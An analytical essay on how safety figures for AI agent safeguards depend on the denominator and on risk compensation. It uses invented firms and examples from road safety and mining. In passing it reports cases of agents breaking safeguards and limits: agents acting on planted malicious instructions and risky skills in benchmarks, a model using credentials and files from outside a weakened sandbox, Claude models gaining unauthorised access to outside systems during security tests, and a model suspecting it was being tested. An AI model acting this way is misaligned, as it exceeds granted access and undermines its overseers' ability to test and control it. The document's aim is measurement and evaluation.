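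Tests of agent safeguards have the same limitation as crash studies. Anthropic reports that its automatic check stops 83% of overeager actions, but that figure is a share of the actions an agent has already attempted. It helps estimate the direct effect, but not how many harmful actions agents will attempt once users give them access to production systems.

The people who choose a safeguard can distort the result in either direction. Winston and colleagues found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to buy airbags, so a simple comparison would make airbags look better than they are. Nganje and colleagues cite earlier research in which aggressive drivers were the first to buy cars with airbags, and accident rates for these cars then fell as calmer drivers bought them too. An early study could have wrongly attributed the first buyers' accidents to the airbags.

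Hoy, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *New Safety Technologies and Vehicle Safety*, tried to remove this problem with Taiwanese insurance records for 2011 and 2012. Across about 2.4 million observations, drivers of cars with better airbags caused fewer accidents. Airbags don't prevent crashes, so the likely reason is that careful people buy cars with better airbags. The researchers then compared 17,002 people with themselves before and after a change of car. Those who moved to worse airbags were less likely to show an increase in claims, as risk compensation predicts. But those who moved to better airbags showed no significant change, so the airbag results only partly support risk compensation. People who moved to better brakes were more likely to have fewer claims, so any riskier driving probably offset only part of the brakes' benefit.

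The first users of an agent safeguard are unlikely to be typical. They may be cautious people who wanted protection before delegating anything, which would tend to produce a large delegation response and a small direct effect. Or they may be people who were already running agents without checks and wanted to be somewhat safer, which would tend to produce the reverse.

A safeguard starts blocking actions on the day a firm installs it, but people need time to learn what it catches and to find new work for the agent. The rise in full automatic approval among Claude Code users took hundreds of sessions. That rise could have had other causes, but if people respond to a safeguard at a roughly similar pace, a two-week trial would capture nearly all of the direct effect and little of the response, so its offset fraction would be too low.

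### What is known about agents

Bhatia and Neuman hypothesize a form of risk compensation in which developers are tempted to weaken checks because agents' actions are easy to undo. They have not measured this in production multi-agent systems, and they note that risk compensation is disputed even in road safety. No later measurement appears to have been published. Their hypothesis is narrower than the question here because it leaves out users who hand over riskier tasks. Weaker checks would appear in the decomposition as a higher harm rate on the same work.

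They propose that every rollback should leave a permanent mark on the record of the agent that caused it, even when the undo works perfectly, much as aviation safety programmes record near misses. This record would also help with measurement, because a good undo function otherwise hides how often agents go wrong. Without it, a firm could fail to notice that people were delegating increasingly risky work until an agent caused irreversible harm.

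Laboratory evidence on automation is mixed. In three experiments, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, found that people took fewer risks when more of a task was automated, but more risks when the automation was more reliable. How much people felt in control seems to partly explain the difference. Risk compensation would predict the reliability result. But the experiments didn't involve delegating real work to an AI agent, and they don't provide an offset fraction.

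Asking people what they would do is easier than observing them, but it is easy to read too much into their answers. Nganje and colleagues asked 2,552 burger eaters how they liked their meat cooked, on a scale from 1 (well done) to 3 (rare). The average answer was 1.96 at first, 1.38 after a warning about dangerous bacteria, and 1.96 again after reassuring news about safety procedures in meat plants. They interpret this as possible dominant offsetting. But everyone received the warning first and the reassurance two weeks later, so the fear may have worn off on its own. Preferences also ended where they had started, and they did not measure illness. A survey that found developers more willing to delegate after reading about a sandbox would have much the same problems.

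A firm can estimate its own offset fraction from records it may already keep. To find the direct effect, it would run the safeguard on actions logged before installation and count the harms the safeguard would have stopped. It would then estimate the total change in harm by comparing teams that have the safeguard with similar teams that don't. Subtracting the direct effect from the total change gives the delegation response, which in the example is +1 − (−8) = +9.

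The main difficulty is noise. With around ten harms a month, chance alone typically moves the monthly count by about three, so a firm of this size would need many months of data to tell an offset of 112.5% from one of 50%.

The offset fraction measures only harm, however precisely it is estimated. A value above 100% means that harm rose, but it doesn't show that people are worse off. Peltzman was testing whether the car regulations had achieved their goal, not weighing costs against benefits. In Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, a participant in the workshop where he first presented his results recalls objecting that faster driving also has a benefit, because it saves time. In the example, the offset fraction is 112.5%, yet net value rises from $40,000 to $228,000 a month. The fraction can also be low when the added delegation is wasteful. If the firm had instead delegated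 100 production tasks that were worth nothing to anyone, the offset fraction for harms would have been only 12.5%, but the added loss would have brought no benefit.

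## Choose what to divide the harm by

The firm's offset fraction of 112.5% compares two totals. Many safety figures instead divide harm by the number of actions, tasks or users, or by the value of the work. The table applies seven measures to the cautious firm, which, after installing its safeguard, began delegating 900 production tasks a month. Its rows are ordered from most to least flattering.

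| Measure (invented monthly figures) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms per $100,000 of work | 20 | 3.4 | −83% |
| Harms on the old (routine) tasks | 10 | 2 | −80% |
| Harms per task | 1% | 0.58% | −42% |
| Total harms | 10 | 11 | +10% |
| Loss per dollar of work | 20 cents | 29 cents | +44% |
| Loss per task | $10 | $48 | +384% |
| Total losses | $10,000 | $92,000 | +820% |

All seven rows come from the same records. A vendor could truthfully advertise that harms per task had fallen by 42%, and a critic could reply, just as truthfully, that losses per task had nearly quintupled. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sums up the same problem with self-driving cars as "the denominator defines the question". Estimating risk from a company's crash count requires knowing how much driving produced it. Even then, a comparison with human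 drivers depends on where and in what conditions the cars drove.

### Incidents or losses

Harms per task fell by 42%, while losses per task rose by 384%. This is the widest gap in the table, and the denominator doesn't explain it, because both figures are divided by tasks. The average loss per harm rose from $1,000 to about $8,364, which outweighed the drop in harms per task.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) scores these two factors separately, measuring how often an agent breaks a constraint and how bad the consequences are when it does, so that an unintended deletion from a database doesn't count the same as a sorting error. The paper multiplies the two scores into a single measure of risk, but treats any deterioration in safety as a separate hard constraint. That makes sense for comparing agents on the same tasks, but applying it to the firm would mean rejecting the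 new arrangement because the average harm has become more severe, even though no type of task has become more dangerous.

Safety researchers in older industries face the same choice. An injury rate counts a bruised hand and a crushed one equally, and Coleman and Kerkering (2007), in *Measuring Mining Safety with Injury Statistics*, propose lost working time as an alternative measure for mines. Losses take more work to establish than incidents because someone has to determine how many days or dollars were lost in each incident.

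Even counting incidents requires deciding what one incident is. If an agent runs a faulty script that deletes 400 files, a firm can log one incident or 400. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, from a search of a public database for conversations in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The search found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Many entries described a single person, but a few described broad patterns of use, and the researchers estimated that the 2025 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. The recorded harm grew sixfold if measured in entries, or at least five-thousandfold if measured in instances. Neither number is a good guide to the true increase, because the database relies on news reports.

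### Who needs which figure

A developer comparing two versions of a safeguard needs to know the direct effect, so the relevant row is the one showing the 80% fall in harms on the old tasks. The developer can't tell from the firm's decision to delegate production work which version catches more harmful actions.

Someone deciding whether to delegate a single task needs the expected loss for that kind of task. The average of $48 is wrong for every task the firm has, since the expected loss is $2 for a protected routine task and $100 for a protected production task. A user who relied on the average would see almost no gain in delegating a routine task worth $50, and would underestimate the risk of a production task by about half.

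An insurer needs to know the total loss to decide how much money to hold, and the loss per task or per dollar of work to set a price. Suppose it had charged the firm $10 a task based on the old records. It would now collect $19,000 a month and pay out $92,000, even though harms per task have fallen.

None of the seven rows is much use to a person exposed to the harm. A customer of the firm cares about the chance of a problem with their own order, not how many tasks the agent completes. If each production harm loses the orders of 20 of the firm's 10,000 customers (two more invented numbers), a customer's chance of losing an order to the agent rises from zero to about 1.8% a month. The firm may never calculate this figure, which has the number of customers as its denominator.

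Regulators need a total as well, because a small risk per task can add up to a lot of harm across thousands of firms. They also need a rate, to tell whether agents are becoming more dangerous or just more common. They mostly get incident reports. Mengesha and colleagues point out that raw counts don't separate how readily people report, how much they use AI, and how much harm each use causes. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents for certain systems. California's law and, from 2027, New York's apply only to a handful of developers and the most serious events. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required reports specific to AI. Data on use are even scarcer, and for most kinds of harm they don't exist or aren't public.

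A percentage calculated from reports isn't necessarily a rate. In *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), 184 of 487 catalogued cases, or 38%, involved actual harm. This doesn't mean that an agent has a 38% chance of causing harm. Many of the other cases are weaknesses that researchers demonstrated or disclosed responsibly, so if researchers reported more of them, the percentage would fall without agents becoming safer.

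Mengesha and colleagues propose to classify harms by the trends in use and in harm per use. If use grows while harm per use falls, they call the trend "Mitigating" and take it as a sign that existing safeguards are working. If both grow, the trend is "Escalating" and needs an urgent response. The cautious firm delegates 90% more tasks than before, so it is Mitigating if a regulator counts harms and Escalating if the regulator counts losses. On routine tasks alone, use is flat and harm is down, so the label is "Receding", which means further intervention may be unnecessary. The production tasks have no label because there is no earlier rate to compare with.

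The scheme's designers accept that one kind of harm allows several valid questions, so this isn't really a flaw. They ask analysts to state who is at risk, what exposes them, which events count and over what period. Many disputes about whether a safeguard worked would shrink if both sides did this. For example, the developer who reports an 80% improvement and the insurer who reports a ninefold increase in claims agree about what happened.

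### How a figure can improve when nothing gets safer

A firm can easily lower its harms per task by adding tasks that can't go wrong. Suppose the firm had never installed the safeguard, and had instead given its agent 1,000 extra pointless tasks a month, such as renaming temporary files. It would still have 10 harms, but among 2,000 tasks, a rate of 0.5%, which is lower than the 0.58% it achieved with the safeguard.

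Splitting tasks lowers the harm rate just as well. If the firm logged each routine task as five smaller ones, it would have 10 harms in 5,000 tasks, or 0.2%, the same rate that the safeguard achieves on routine work. This could happen without anyone being dishonest. An agent might begin handing parts of a job to helper agents, each with its own entry in the log, or a software update might change what gets logged as a task.

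Harm per action has the same weakness, and it also makes long tasks look safer than they are. If a routine task takes 20 actions and a production task takes 200 (also invented figures), harms per action fall by 89% when the firm adds production work. Most of the extra actions are harmless steps such as reading files. Only about one in fourteen of the Codex actions in OpenAI's snapshot needed approval, so the rate of harm per action would be about fourteen times lower than the rate per action that needed approval. Crash rates per mile have a similar problem. According to *Traffic Safety and the Driver*, the risk of a crash is enormously higher while driving through an intersection than between intersections, so a rate per mile mostly averages over stretches where a crash is unlikely.

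A narrower denominator counts only the occasions when harm was possible. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) does this for agents working in environments with planted hazards, and records whether the text of each hazard reached the agent. With Qwen3.5 122B-A10B, the agent read a planted malicious instruction in only 44% of runs. The failure associated with that instruction occurred in 10% of all runs, but in 22% of the runs in which the agent read it. An agent that opened fewer files or gave up sooner would look safer per run without having better judgement. The 22% figure is therefore better for comparing how agents handle a hazard, while the 10% figure is better for predicting how often something will go wrong, as long as real work resembles the test.

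Adding pointless tasks doesn't reduce total harm, but a safeguard can bring it to zero by blocking everything. Some rates have the same problem. *CORA* (2026), which studies a safeguard for agents that operate phone apps, divides the number of harmful steps carried out by all the steps evaluated, and also by only the steps the agent was able to carry out. If the safeguard blocks every step, both rates are zero, the second by convention because its denominator is zero.

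Blocking some harmless steps can make an agent look more dangerous if harm is divided by executed steps. Suppose an agent proposes 100 steps and carries out 90, two of which are harmful. The harm rate is 2% of proposed steps and 2.2% of executed ones. If the safeguard blocks 40 more steps, all harmless, the agent becomes less useful and does the same amount of harm, but the rate among executed steps rises to 4%. The rate among proposed steps stays at 2%.

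It is sensible to report useful work alongside harm. In its tests of robots controlled by agents, *LEASH* (2026) labels each run as harmful, safely completed, or safe but incomplete, and reports both the harm rate and the rate of safe completions. A safeguard that prevents accidents by freezing the robot then has a low harm rate but also a low rate of safe completions.

Dividing by the value of the work avoids some of these tricks. Pointless tasks add no value, and splitting a task in five leaves its total value unchanged. But somebody has to estimate that value, and the result can depend on the estimate. The firm values each production task at $300, so its loss per dollar of work rises. If it valued each one at more than about $456, the same losses would produce a lower loss per dollar. A team that wants to keep its agent therefore has a reason to prefer the higher estimate.

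### Every type of task gets safer, but the average gets worse

A change in the mix of tasks can reverse a trend even if nobody manipulates the figures. Another invented firm delegates 900 routine tasks a month, each with a 1% chance of harm, and 100 production tasks, each with a 5% chance. It averages 9 + 5 = 14 harms a month, or 1.4% of its tasks. A safeguard then halves both risks, and the firm responds by making production tasks a larger share of what it delegates.

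| Invented monthly figures | Tasks before | Harm rate before | Tasks after | Harm rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 1% | 400 | 0.5% |
| Production | 100 | 5% | 600 | 2.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 1.4% | 1,000 | 1.7% |

Each type of task is half as dangerous as it was, but the average task is more dangerous because production tasks have grown from 10% of the total to 60%. Any share above 45% would have raised the average danger.

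Epidemiologists face this problem when they compare death rates in places with older and younger populations, and they usually solve it by applying both sets of rates to the same population. The same method shows that the safeguard halved the firm's risk with either mix of tasks. If the firm applies its new rates to its old mix, it gets 0.7%, half the original 1.4%. If it applies its old rates to the new mix, it gets 3.4%, twice the actual 1.7%.

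The adjustment needs a harm rate for each type of task before and after, and the cautious firm has no earlier record for production tasks, only an estimate of 5%. The types also have to be narrow enough. If staff gradually give the agent harder jobs that the log still labels "routine", the recorded rate for routine tasks will rise and the safeguard will appear to be getting less effective. The unadjusted 1.7% still matters, because the second firm has 17 harms a month instead of 14, and an insurer that charged for the adjusted rate would lose money.

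### Harm that does not grow in step with use

Dividing by use works best when twice as much use brings twice as much harm. Ezra Hauer, a road-safety researcher, argued that accidents rarely rise in proportion to traffic. If accidents increase more slowly than traffic, the accident rate falls as a road gets busier, even though nobody has improved the road. Hauer concluded that researchers need to know the whole relationship between accidents and traffic, not just the amount of traffic.

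Suppose an agent's harms grow with the number of tasks raised to the power 0.8, another invented figure. Doubling the number of tasks would increase harms by 74%, so harms per task would fall by 13% even though the agent and the safeguard hadn't changed. If the power were 1.2, the same doubling would raise harms per task by about 15%.

With agents, harm could grow more slowly than use because a team that fixes the cause of one failure protects all later tasks. It could also grow faster, because agents that share a code repository interfere with each other or because reviewers get tired. Anthropic's hired testers, for example, refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. If a firm relies on people to approve actions, delegating more in a day could therefore make each dangerous action more likely to get through.

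This is most likely to mislead in a pilot. If the cautious firm tries 50 production tasks a month and measures a 1% chance of harm, it has learned about the risk at 50 tasks a month, not at 900. It can get some idea of how the risk changes with the number of tasks by expanding in stages and comparing busy weeks with quiet ones, provided the tasks are similar.

### Coal by the ton and by the miner

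US coal mining is a well-known case in which two denominators appear to give opposite answers. The risk analysts Edmund Crouch and Richard Wilson drew attention to it, and official figures partly support them. *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*, from the US mine safety regulator (MSHA), lists 643 deaths among 483,239 miners in 1950 and 260 among 144,480 in 1970. *Coal Production, Selected Years, 1949-2011*, from the government's energy statistics agency (EIA), shows annual output rising from 560.4 million to 612.7 million short tons over the same period. Deaths per million tons therefore fell by 63%, from 1.15 to 0.42, while deaths per thousand miners rose by 35%, from 1.33 to 1.80. The rate per miner rose because employment fell by 70% while total deaths fell by 60%.

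The rise in deaths per miner depends heavily on which years are compared. One bad explosion can change the annual figure, and the rate was much higher in 1951 than in 1950. Averaging over the five years around each date gives 1.54 deaths per thousand miners for 1950 and 1.55 for 1970. So the safer conclusion is that far fewer miners died per ton of coal, while a year of mining remained about as deadly.

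The main reason is that output per miner more than tripled, from about 1,160 tons a year to about 4,240. Surface mining, which needs fewer workers per ton, grew from 25% to 44% of output. When each miner produces more coal, deaths per ton fall even if the job is no less dangerous. The same effect appears in the firm's harms per $100,000 of work, which fell by 83%. That is slightly more than the 80% of harms that the safeguard stops, because a production task is worth six times as much as a routine one.

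In the 1920s, people were already arguing about what to divide deaths by. In *Reuben Williams and His Brothers*, a labour magazine article, Silverman (1927) accused statisticians of dividing by tonnage to cover up the slaughter in American mines. She quoted the statistician Royal Meeker, who thought the only fair basis was the hours workers spent exposed to the danger. By her figures, American mines had 4.26 deaths a year per thousand full-time workers in the decade up to 1921, more than three times the British rate of 1.29. But she also reported that an American miner produced three times as much coal a day as an English one, so American mines would have been only about 10% deadlier per ton.

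Silverman was right that tonnage is the wrong denominator for judging how mine owners treated their workers. It is a reasonable one for a country comparing how many deaths coal and other fuels cause, since the country has to get its energy from somewhere. Even deaths per miner is only a substitute for Meeker's measure. If miners worked longer hours in 1970 than in 1950, an hour underground had become safer even though a year of mining had not.

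### Fewer deaths because children stayed off the streets

Total harm can also fall because people give up something they valued. *One False Move* (Hillman, Adams and Whitelegg, 1990) documented a case of this, and *Children's independent mobility*, a later comparison of England and Germany, summarises its findings. The share of English seven- and eight-year-olds surveyed who could go to school without an adult fell from 80% in 1971 to 9% in 1990. Over the same period, traffic in Britain nearly doubled and child deaths on the roads nearly halved.

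On those figures, child deaths per mile driven fell by nearly three quarters. Hillman, Adams and Whitelegg argued that parents had removed the children from the danger, and Hillman and Adams (2023), in *Children's Freedom and Safety*, name parents' fear of traffic as the main reason. An official who looked only at casualties would miss this and think the roads had become much safer for children. Hillman and Adams add that half as many children were dying on British roads each year as in 1923, despite a more than 25-fold increase in traffic, and call accident statistics a misleading measure of children's safety.

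Keeping children off the streets probably doesn't explain the whole fall in deaths. Death records and travel surveys for England and Wales show that child pedestrian deaths per mile walked fell by about 24% between 1985 and 1992, while children also walked less. But a mile walked with a parent is likely to be safer than a mile walked alone, so some of the fall in the rate per mile may also come from children's loss of independence. Heavy traffic didn't force parents to restrict their children, since West German children in comparable areas had much more freedom even though car ownership there was higher.

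A casualty count doesn't include the harms of this caution. Children lost freedom, and parents spent far more time taking them places. Driving them also added to the traffic, which increased the danger for children who still walked.

The cautious firm's clean record on production tasks before its safeguard has the same defect. The firm withheld that work out of fear, so the record doesn't show that the work was safe. It is therefore a mistake to treat those months as a standard of safety and blame the safeguard for the nine production harms that followed. This is a good argument against judging by total harm alone, but it doesn't show that the firm should have delegated the work, just as the survey doesn't show that parents were wrong to keep their children in.

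The choice of denominator can also reflect a judgement about what is worth having. Dividing deaths by miles driven treats more driving with the same number of deaths as progress, while a count of child deaths gives no weight to the value of a child's walk to school. Likewise, people who see riskier delegation as the purpose of a safeguard will tend to divide harm by tasks or value, and people who see it as offsetting the safeguard's benefit will tend to use total harm.

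### Disagreements that remain

Even if everyone involved with the firm agreed to judge the safeguard by loss per dollar of work, which rose from 20 cents to 29, they could still disagree about the value of the work. The firm now keeps 71 cents of each dollar, which is a good result if a production task is really worth $300 but a bad one if staff delegate tasks that nobody needed.

Even if everyone agreed on the measure, it would not show whether people knew what they were accepting. The loss per dollar is the same whether they understood the risk or not. If the staff believed the safeguard stopped 99% of harms, they may have delegated some production tasks that they would have refused to delegate had they known it stops 80%.

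The firm and its customers could also agree on the 29 cents but disagree about who should pay it. If the firm keeps the whole dollar and its customers bear most of the loss, the ratio may look attractive to the firm, but it gives the customers no reason to accept the arrangement.

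## Check the denominator in published safety figures

Anyone with the firm's records can calculate all seven measures and see how much they differ, but readers of a published safety figure usually get a single percentage. To interpret it, they need to know what the publisher counted, what it divided by, and whether people were delegating the same work throughout.

### Benchmarks hold the work fixed

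A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks. Nobody can respond to a safeguard by adding riskier tasks to the set, so a benchmark can measure only the safeguard's direct effect. That makes it useful for comparing safeguards, but the result depends heavily on what the researchers count.

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested an agent on 45 ordinary computer tasks, each with a planted hazard. In one, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, and the agent should leave the browser's history from other sites alone. The researchers used only tasks whose original versions the agent could complete, so a failure would point to a safety problem rather than a lack of skill. Without a guardrail, the agent completed 62.2% of the tasks safely. In the other 37.8%, it did what the user asked but broke a safety condition.

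The researchers then added a second model that reviewed each action before it ran and could send it back for revision. Unsafe completions fell from 17 to 15, or 33.3% of runs, while safe ones stayed at 62.2%. The remaining 4.4% stopped because the reviewer had rejected three proposals in a row. The reviewer turned one unsafe run into a safe one and halted another, but it also halted a run that had succeeded without it. Its catch rate was therefore 2 out of 17, or about 12%, and a repeat could easily give a different result with numbers this small.

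The same guardrail looks much better when scored per action. It correctly classified 79.9% of 324 single actions that people had labelled, and its published scores imply that it recognised about 70% of the unsafe ones. Vendors and critics could therefore quote whichever of the 70% and 12% figures suits them. Part of the gap comes from the choice of actions. For 107 of the 128 unsafe examples, the researchers had asked a model to invent a new task partway through the user's own, so the unsafe action often had nothing to do with what the user wanted. The guardrail was right only half the time on the 58 actions from the tasks with planted hazards, where an unsafe action can look like progress.

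The 37.8% and 33.3% figures come from tasks that all contained a hazard, so they don't estimate how often agents cause harm in ordinary use. Estimating that also requires knowing how common such hazards are. *OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough way to do this for "skills", packages of instructions and code that people download to extend an agent. The paper tested 15 combinations of model and agent software on 263 risky skills, and even the safest combination took an unsafe action with 17% of them. But the paper started with 175,891 skills, and its filters flagged only 1,799, or about 1%, as likely to be risky. For someone using that combination and choosing skills at random, the chance of an unsafe action would be closer to 0.17% than to 17%. This is only a guide to the order of magnitude, since the filters probably missed some risky skills and people don't choose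 skills at random.

The mix of hazards in a benchmark also affects the result. Liu and colleagues included 139 skills that were plainly malicious and 124 that were dangerous only in certain circumstances, for example if the user hadn't authorised what the skill did. On average, agents acted unsafely with 22.0% of the first group and 35.6% of the second. The same agents would have looked considerably more dangerous on a benchmark containing only the second group.

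Counting failed runs in the denominator can reverse a ranking. In OpenAI's Codex software, the model GLM 5.1 has a slightly lower published rate of unsafe runs than GPT-5.4 (18.63% versus 19.39%), but 8.75% of GLM 5.1's runs ended in a technical failure and the published rate includes them in the denominator. Excluding them raises its rate to 20.4%. GPT-5.4 had no such failures, so it then has the lower rate. Both gaps are probably too small to be a reason to choose either model.

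Liu and colleagues also wrote a guard, a set of safety instructions packaged as a skill. Across four agents, the average share of unsafe runs fell from 34% to 31% when the agent could choose whether to load the guard, and to 18% when the researchers always loaded it. They based the guard on the benchmark's own risk categories, which may make it look more effective than it is. On a separate set of 40 harmless skills, the optional guard wrongly blocked 1.88% and the always-loaded guard 22.5%.

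The value of the always-loaded guard depends on how rare risky skills are. If 10 out of 1,000 skills are risky, in line with the 1% above, always loading the guard would prevent about 1.6 unsafe runs and block about 223 harmless skills. The optional guard would prevent about 0.3 unsafe runs and block about 19 harmless skills. Someone who loses more than a fifth of their harmless skills may well turn the guard off and lose its protection. The benchmark can't detect this because it doesn't include users.

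### Rates in developers' own reports

Developers publish similar test rates for their models. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, which it had tested in a deliberately weakened sandbox. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of test scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. The size of the improvement depends on which model is used for comparison. The rate is 92% lower than that of Mythos 5, but a customer switching from Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, would gain almost nothing on this test because Opus 5.5 scored 3.3%.

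The 3.1% is a rate per scenario in a setting that Anthropic had deliberately made weaker, so it doesn't mean that three in every hundred real tasks go wrong in this way. Suppose a firm delegates 100,000 tasks a month and one in a thousand gives the agent a comparable opportunity (both figures are invented). With 100 opportunities, the test rates would imply about 39 incidents a month with Mythos 5 and three with Mythos 5.2. The harm from those incidents needs a separate estimate, since reading an outside file may do no damage at all.

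A better-behaved model can change what people delegate, just as a sandbox can. The new model would cause more incidents of this kind than the old one only if it had more than about 12.6 times as many opportunities (39 divided by 3.1), which could happen if the firm opened up systems it had previously kept closed. The test rate also may not carry over to real work. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and that Anthropic thinks this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

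Anthropic used a much finer denominator in its September 2026 report on the previous version, Mythos 5.1. Its monitoring found certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model). This looks about 300 times smaller than 3.1%, but the two rates cover different behaviour. They would not be comparable even if the behaviour were the same, because one long task can take hundreds of completions. In the invented example, a routine task takes 20 actions and a production task 200. If each action takes one completion and every completion carries an independent 0.01% risk, the chance of at least one unwanted action is about 0.2% for a routine task and 2% for a production task. If the unwanted actions cluster in a few sessions, fewer tasks are affected. Anthropic could resolve this uncertainty by also publishing the share of tasks with at least one unwanted action.

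Counts of blocked requests are harder still to interpret. Pogorelec reports that in early testing Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks by its cybersecurity and biology misuse classifiers with Claude Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Blocks could have fallen because the classifiers stopped rejecting harmless requests, because users made fewer dangerous ones, or because the classifiers missed more. Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before, which would rule out the last explanation, but readers can't confirm that claim from the percentage alone. They would need the number of requests and the shares of blocked and of unblocked requests that were dangerous.

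Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with strong misuse safeguards on Fable. Any difference in harm between the two therefore can't come from the model, but it could easily come from the work they are used for rather than from the safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations have to apply for Mythos, and they apply because they want to do the security and biology work that Fable blocks.

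### What a million tool calls can show

Most of the figures so far come from tests, but Anthropic has also studied what agents do for its customers. It sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message) from late 2025 and early 2026. About 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic calls these figures reassuring but adds that averages can obscure the riskiest uses.

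Anthropic sampled calls, not tasks, so a task with a thousand calls counts a thousand times as much as a task with one. Suppose one agent makes 1,200 calls while rewriting a program, none of them irreversible, and ten others each answer a customer in five calls, the last of which sends an email. In this example, invented to match Anthropic's result, 10 of the 1,250 calls (0.8%) are irreversible, but 10 of the 11 tasks (91%) include an irreversible action. If one of the 11 tasks had sent all ten emails, the share of calls would still be 0.8%, but the share of tasks would be only about 9%. So readers can infer very little from the 0.8% about how many tasks include an irreversible action.

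Anthropic lists this weighting as a limitation that it couldn't correct for, because it can't reliably link separate calls from its customers' agents into sessions. Software work, which often involves long runs of file edits, made up nearly half of the calls.

The 73% figure for human involvement is a share of calls, not tasks. Anthropic treats it as an upper bound because its checks found that Claude, which made the classifications, sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. But the share of tasks with a person involved could be higher than the share of calls. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and only 67% on complex ones, and complex tasks probably take more calls, which would pull the average down.

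The three percentages also don't show how the groups overlap, which is a more serious problem for judging risk. If 80% of calls have a safeguard, 20% appear to have none. If irreversible calls were as likely as other calls to have a safeguard, 0.16% of all calls, or about 1,600 in the sample, would be both irreversible and unprotected. The true share could be anywhere from zero to the full 0.8%. It would be near zero if customers take the most care over actions they can't undo, and near 0.8% if the unprotected agents are the ones sending the emails. A table of irreversible calls by type of safeguard would be more useful than the three headline figures.

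Only 0.8% of calls in the sample were irreversible, but that is about 8,000 calls, and the same share of a billion calls would be 8 million. Most irreversible actions, such as emails to customers, are probably harmless. But if the number of calls tripled and the irreversible share halved, there would still be 50% more irreversible actions.

The sample also doesn't control for what people choose to delegate. Anthropic found one group of calls that deployed fixes to live web applications, much like the firm's production tasks. If better safeguards lead customers to delegate more of that work, a comparison with a later survey would need to be adjusted for the mix of tasks, just as a firm's harm rate would.

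### Incident counts without usage

Incident databases have the opposite problem, because they list harms but not the amount of use that produced them. Agent use is growing quickly. According to Anthropic, coding agents are now active in more than twice as large a share of GitHub projects as in late 2025. If a database recorded twice as many coding-agent incidents over the same period, the number of incidents per project using agents might not have risen. If each project also used its agents for longer, incidents per hour of use might even have fallen.

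A published denominator can also be far too broad. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. Anthropic found the first three after scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the model could have had internet access. It found the fourth by searching relevant transcripts that the scan had missed. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious.

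Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is more than 2,500 times lower, even though the models behaved no differently and the number of known incidents rose. Anthropic gives the 481 million figure to show how widely it searched, not as the basis for a rate. Using it as a denominator would understate the risk by including transcripts in which the incident could hardly have occurred. Even 141,000 may be too large a denominator, because all four incidents happened in tests from one outside partner, where a configuration error had connected the model to the internet while it was told that it had no access.

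### Robotaxis can have both a rate and a total

Unlike the keepers of incident databases, robotaxi companies know how far their cars have driven, so they can publish both crashes per mile and total crashes. As a fleet grows, the rate can easily fall while the total rises.

In an invented example, a robotaxi fleet drives 10 million miles in its first year and has 20 injury crashes, or 2 per million miles. In its second year it drives 50 million miles and has 75, or 1.5 per million. Human drivers on the same roads, at the same times of day, have 4 per million. The fleet's crash rate has fallen by 25% and is well below the human rate, but its total crashes have almost quadrupled. The company will prefer to report the rate. A resident who sees 55 more robotaxi crashes than last year may think the technology is getting worse.

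Whether the fleet made the roads safer depends on what would have happened without it. If people would otherwise have driven all 50 million miles themselves, they would have had 200 injury crashes, so the robotaxis prevented 125. If every passenger would have stayed at home or taken a train, with no crashes, the fleet added 75. The number of crashes stays the same if robotaxis replace human driving on 37.5% of their miles, since 37.5% of 200 is 75. A rate per mile, however accurate, can't show whether the real share is above or below 37.5%. Cheap rides might lead people to travel more, much as a safeguard might lead a firm to delegate work that nobody did before.

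A change in where the cars drive can also distort the trend in the rate. If the company expanded from quiet suburbs to a city centre in its second year, the 25% fall would understate the improvement. If it expanded onto motorways with few junctions, some of the fall would come from easier driving.

### Figures that would let others check the verdict

A developer or firm that reports on an agent safeguard could settle many of these questions by publishing a few more numbers:

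- how many tasks of each type people delegated before and after the safeguard, and what counts as one task
- the harms and losses for each type of task, including harms that somebody undid, and how the publisher looked for them
- how many harmful actions the agent attempted, how many of those the safeguard stopped, and how many harmless actions it blocked
- how many tasks included an irreversible action, and how many of those had no safeguard or no person watching
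- what similar users without the safeguard delegated over the same period, and who, if anyone, did the new work before

With the first two items, a reader of the cautious firm's report could recalculate five of the seven measures in its table. The other two also require an estimate of the work's value, which the firm can't get from its incident logs.

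## Value the work that people newly delegate

Anthropic says its developers are more productive because it now gives its agents wider access. That access is enough to take down one of the company's internal services, and in May 2026 Anthropic explained why it thinks the risk is worth taking. It separates the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage one could do. Safeguards and better training have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage keeps growing as agents gain abilities and access. But agents can now do work that used to take a person or a whole team, so not deploying them means giving up more than it once did. Anthropic concludes that this strongly favors adoption, as long as it can make the products safe.

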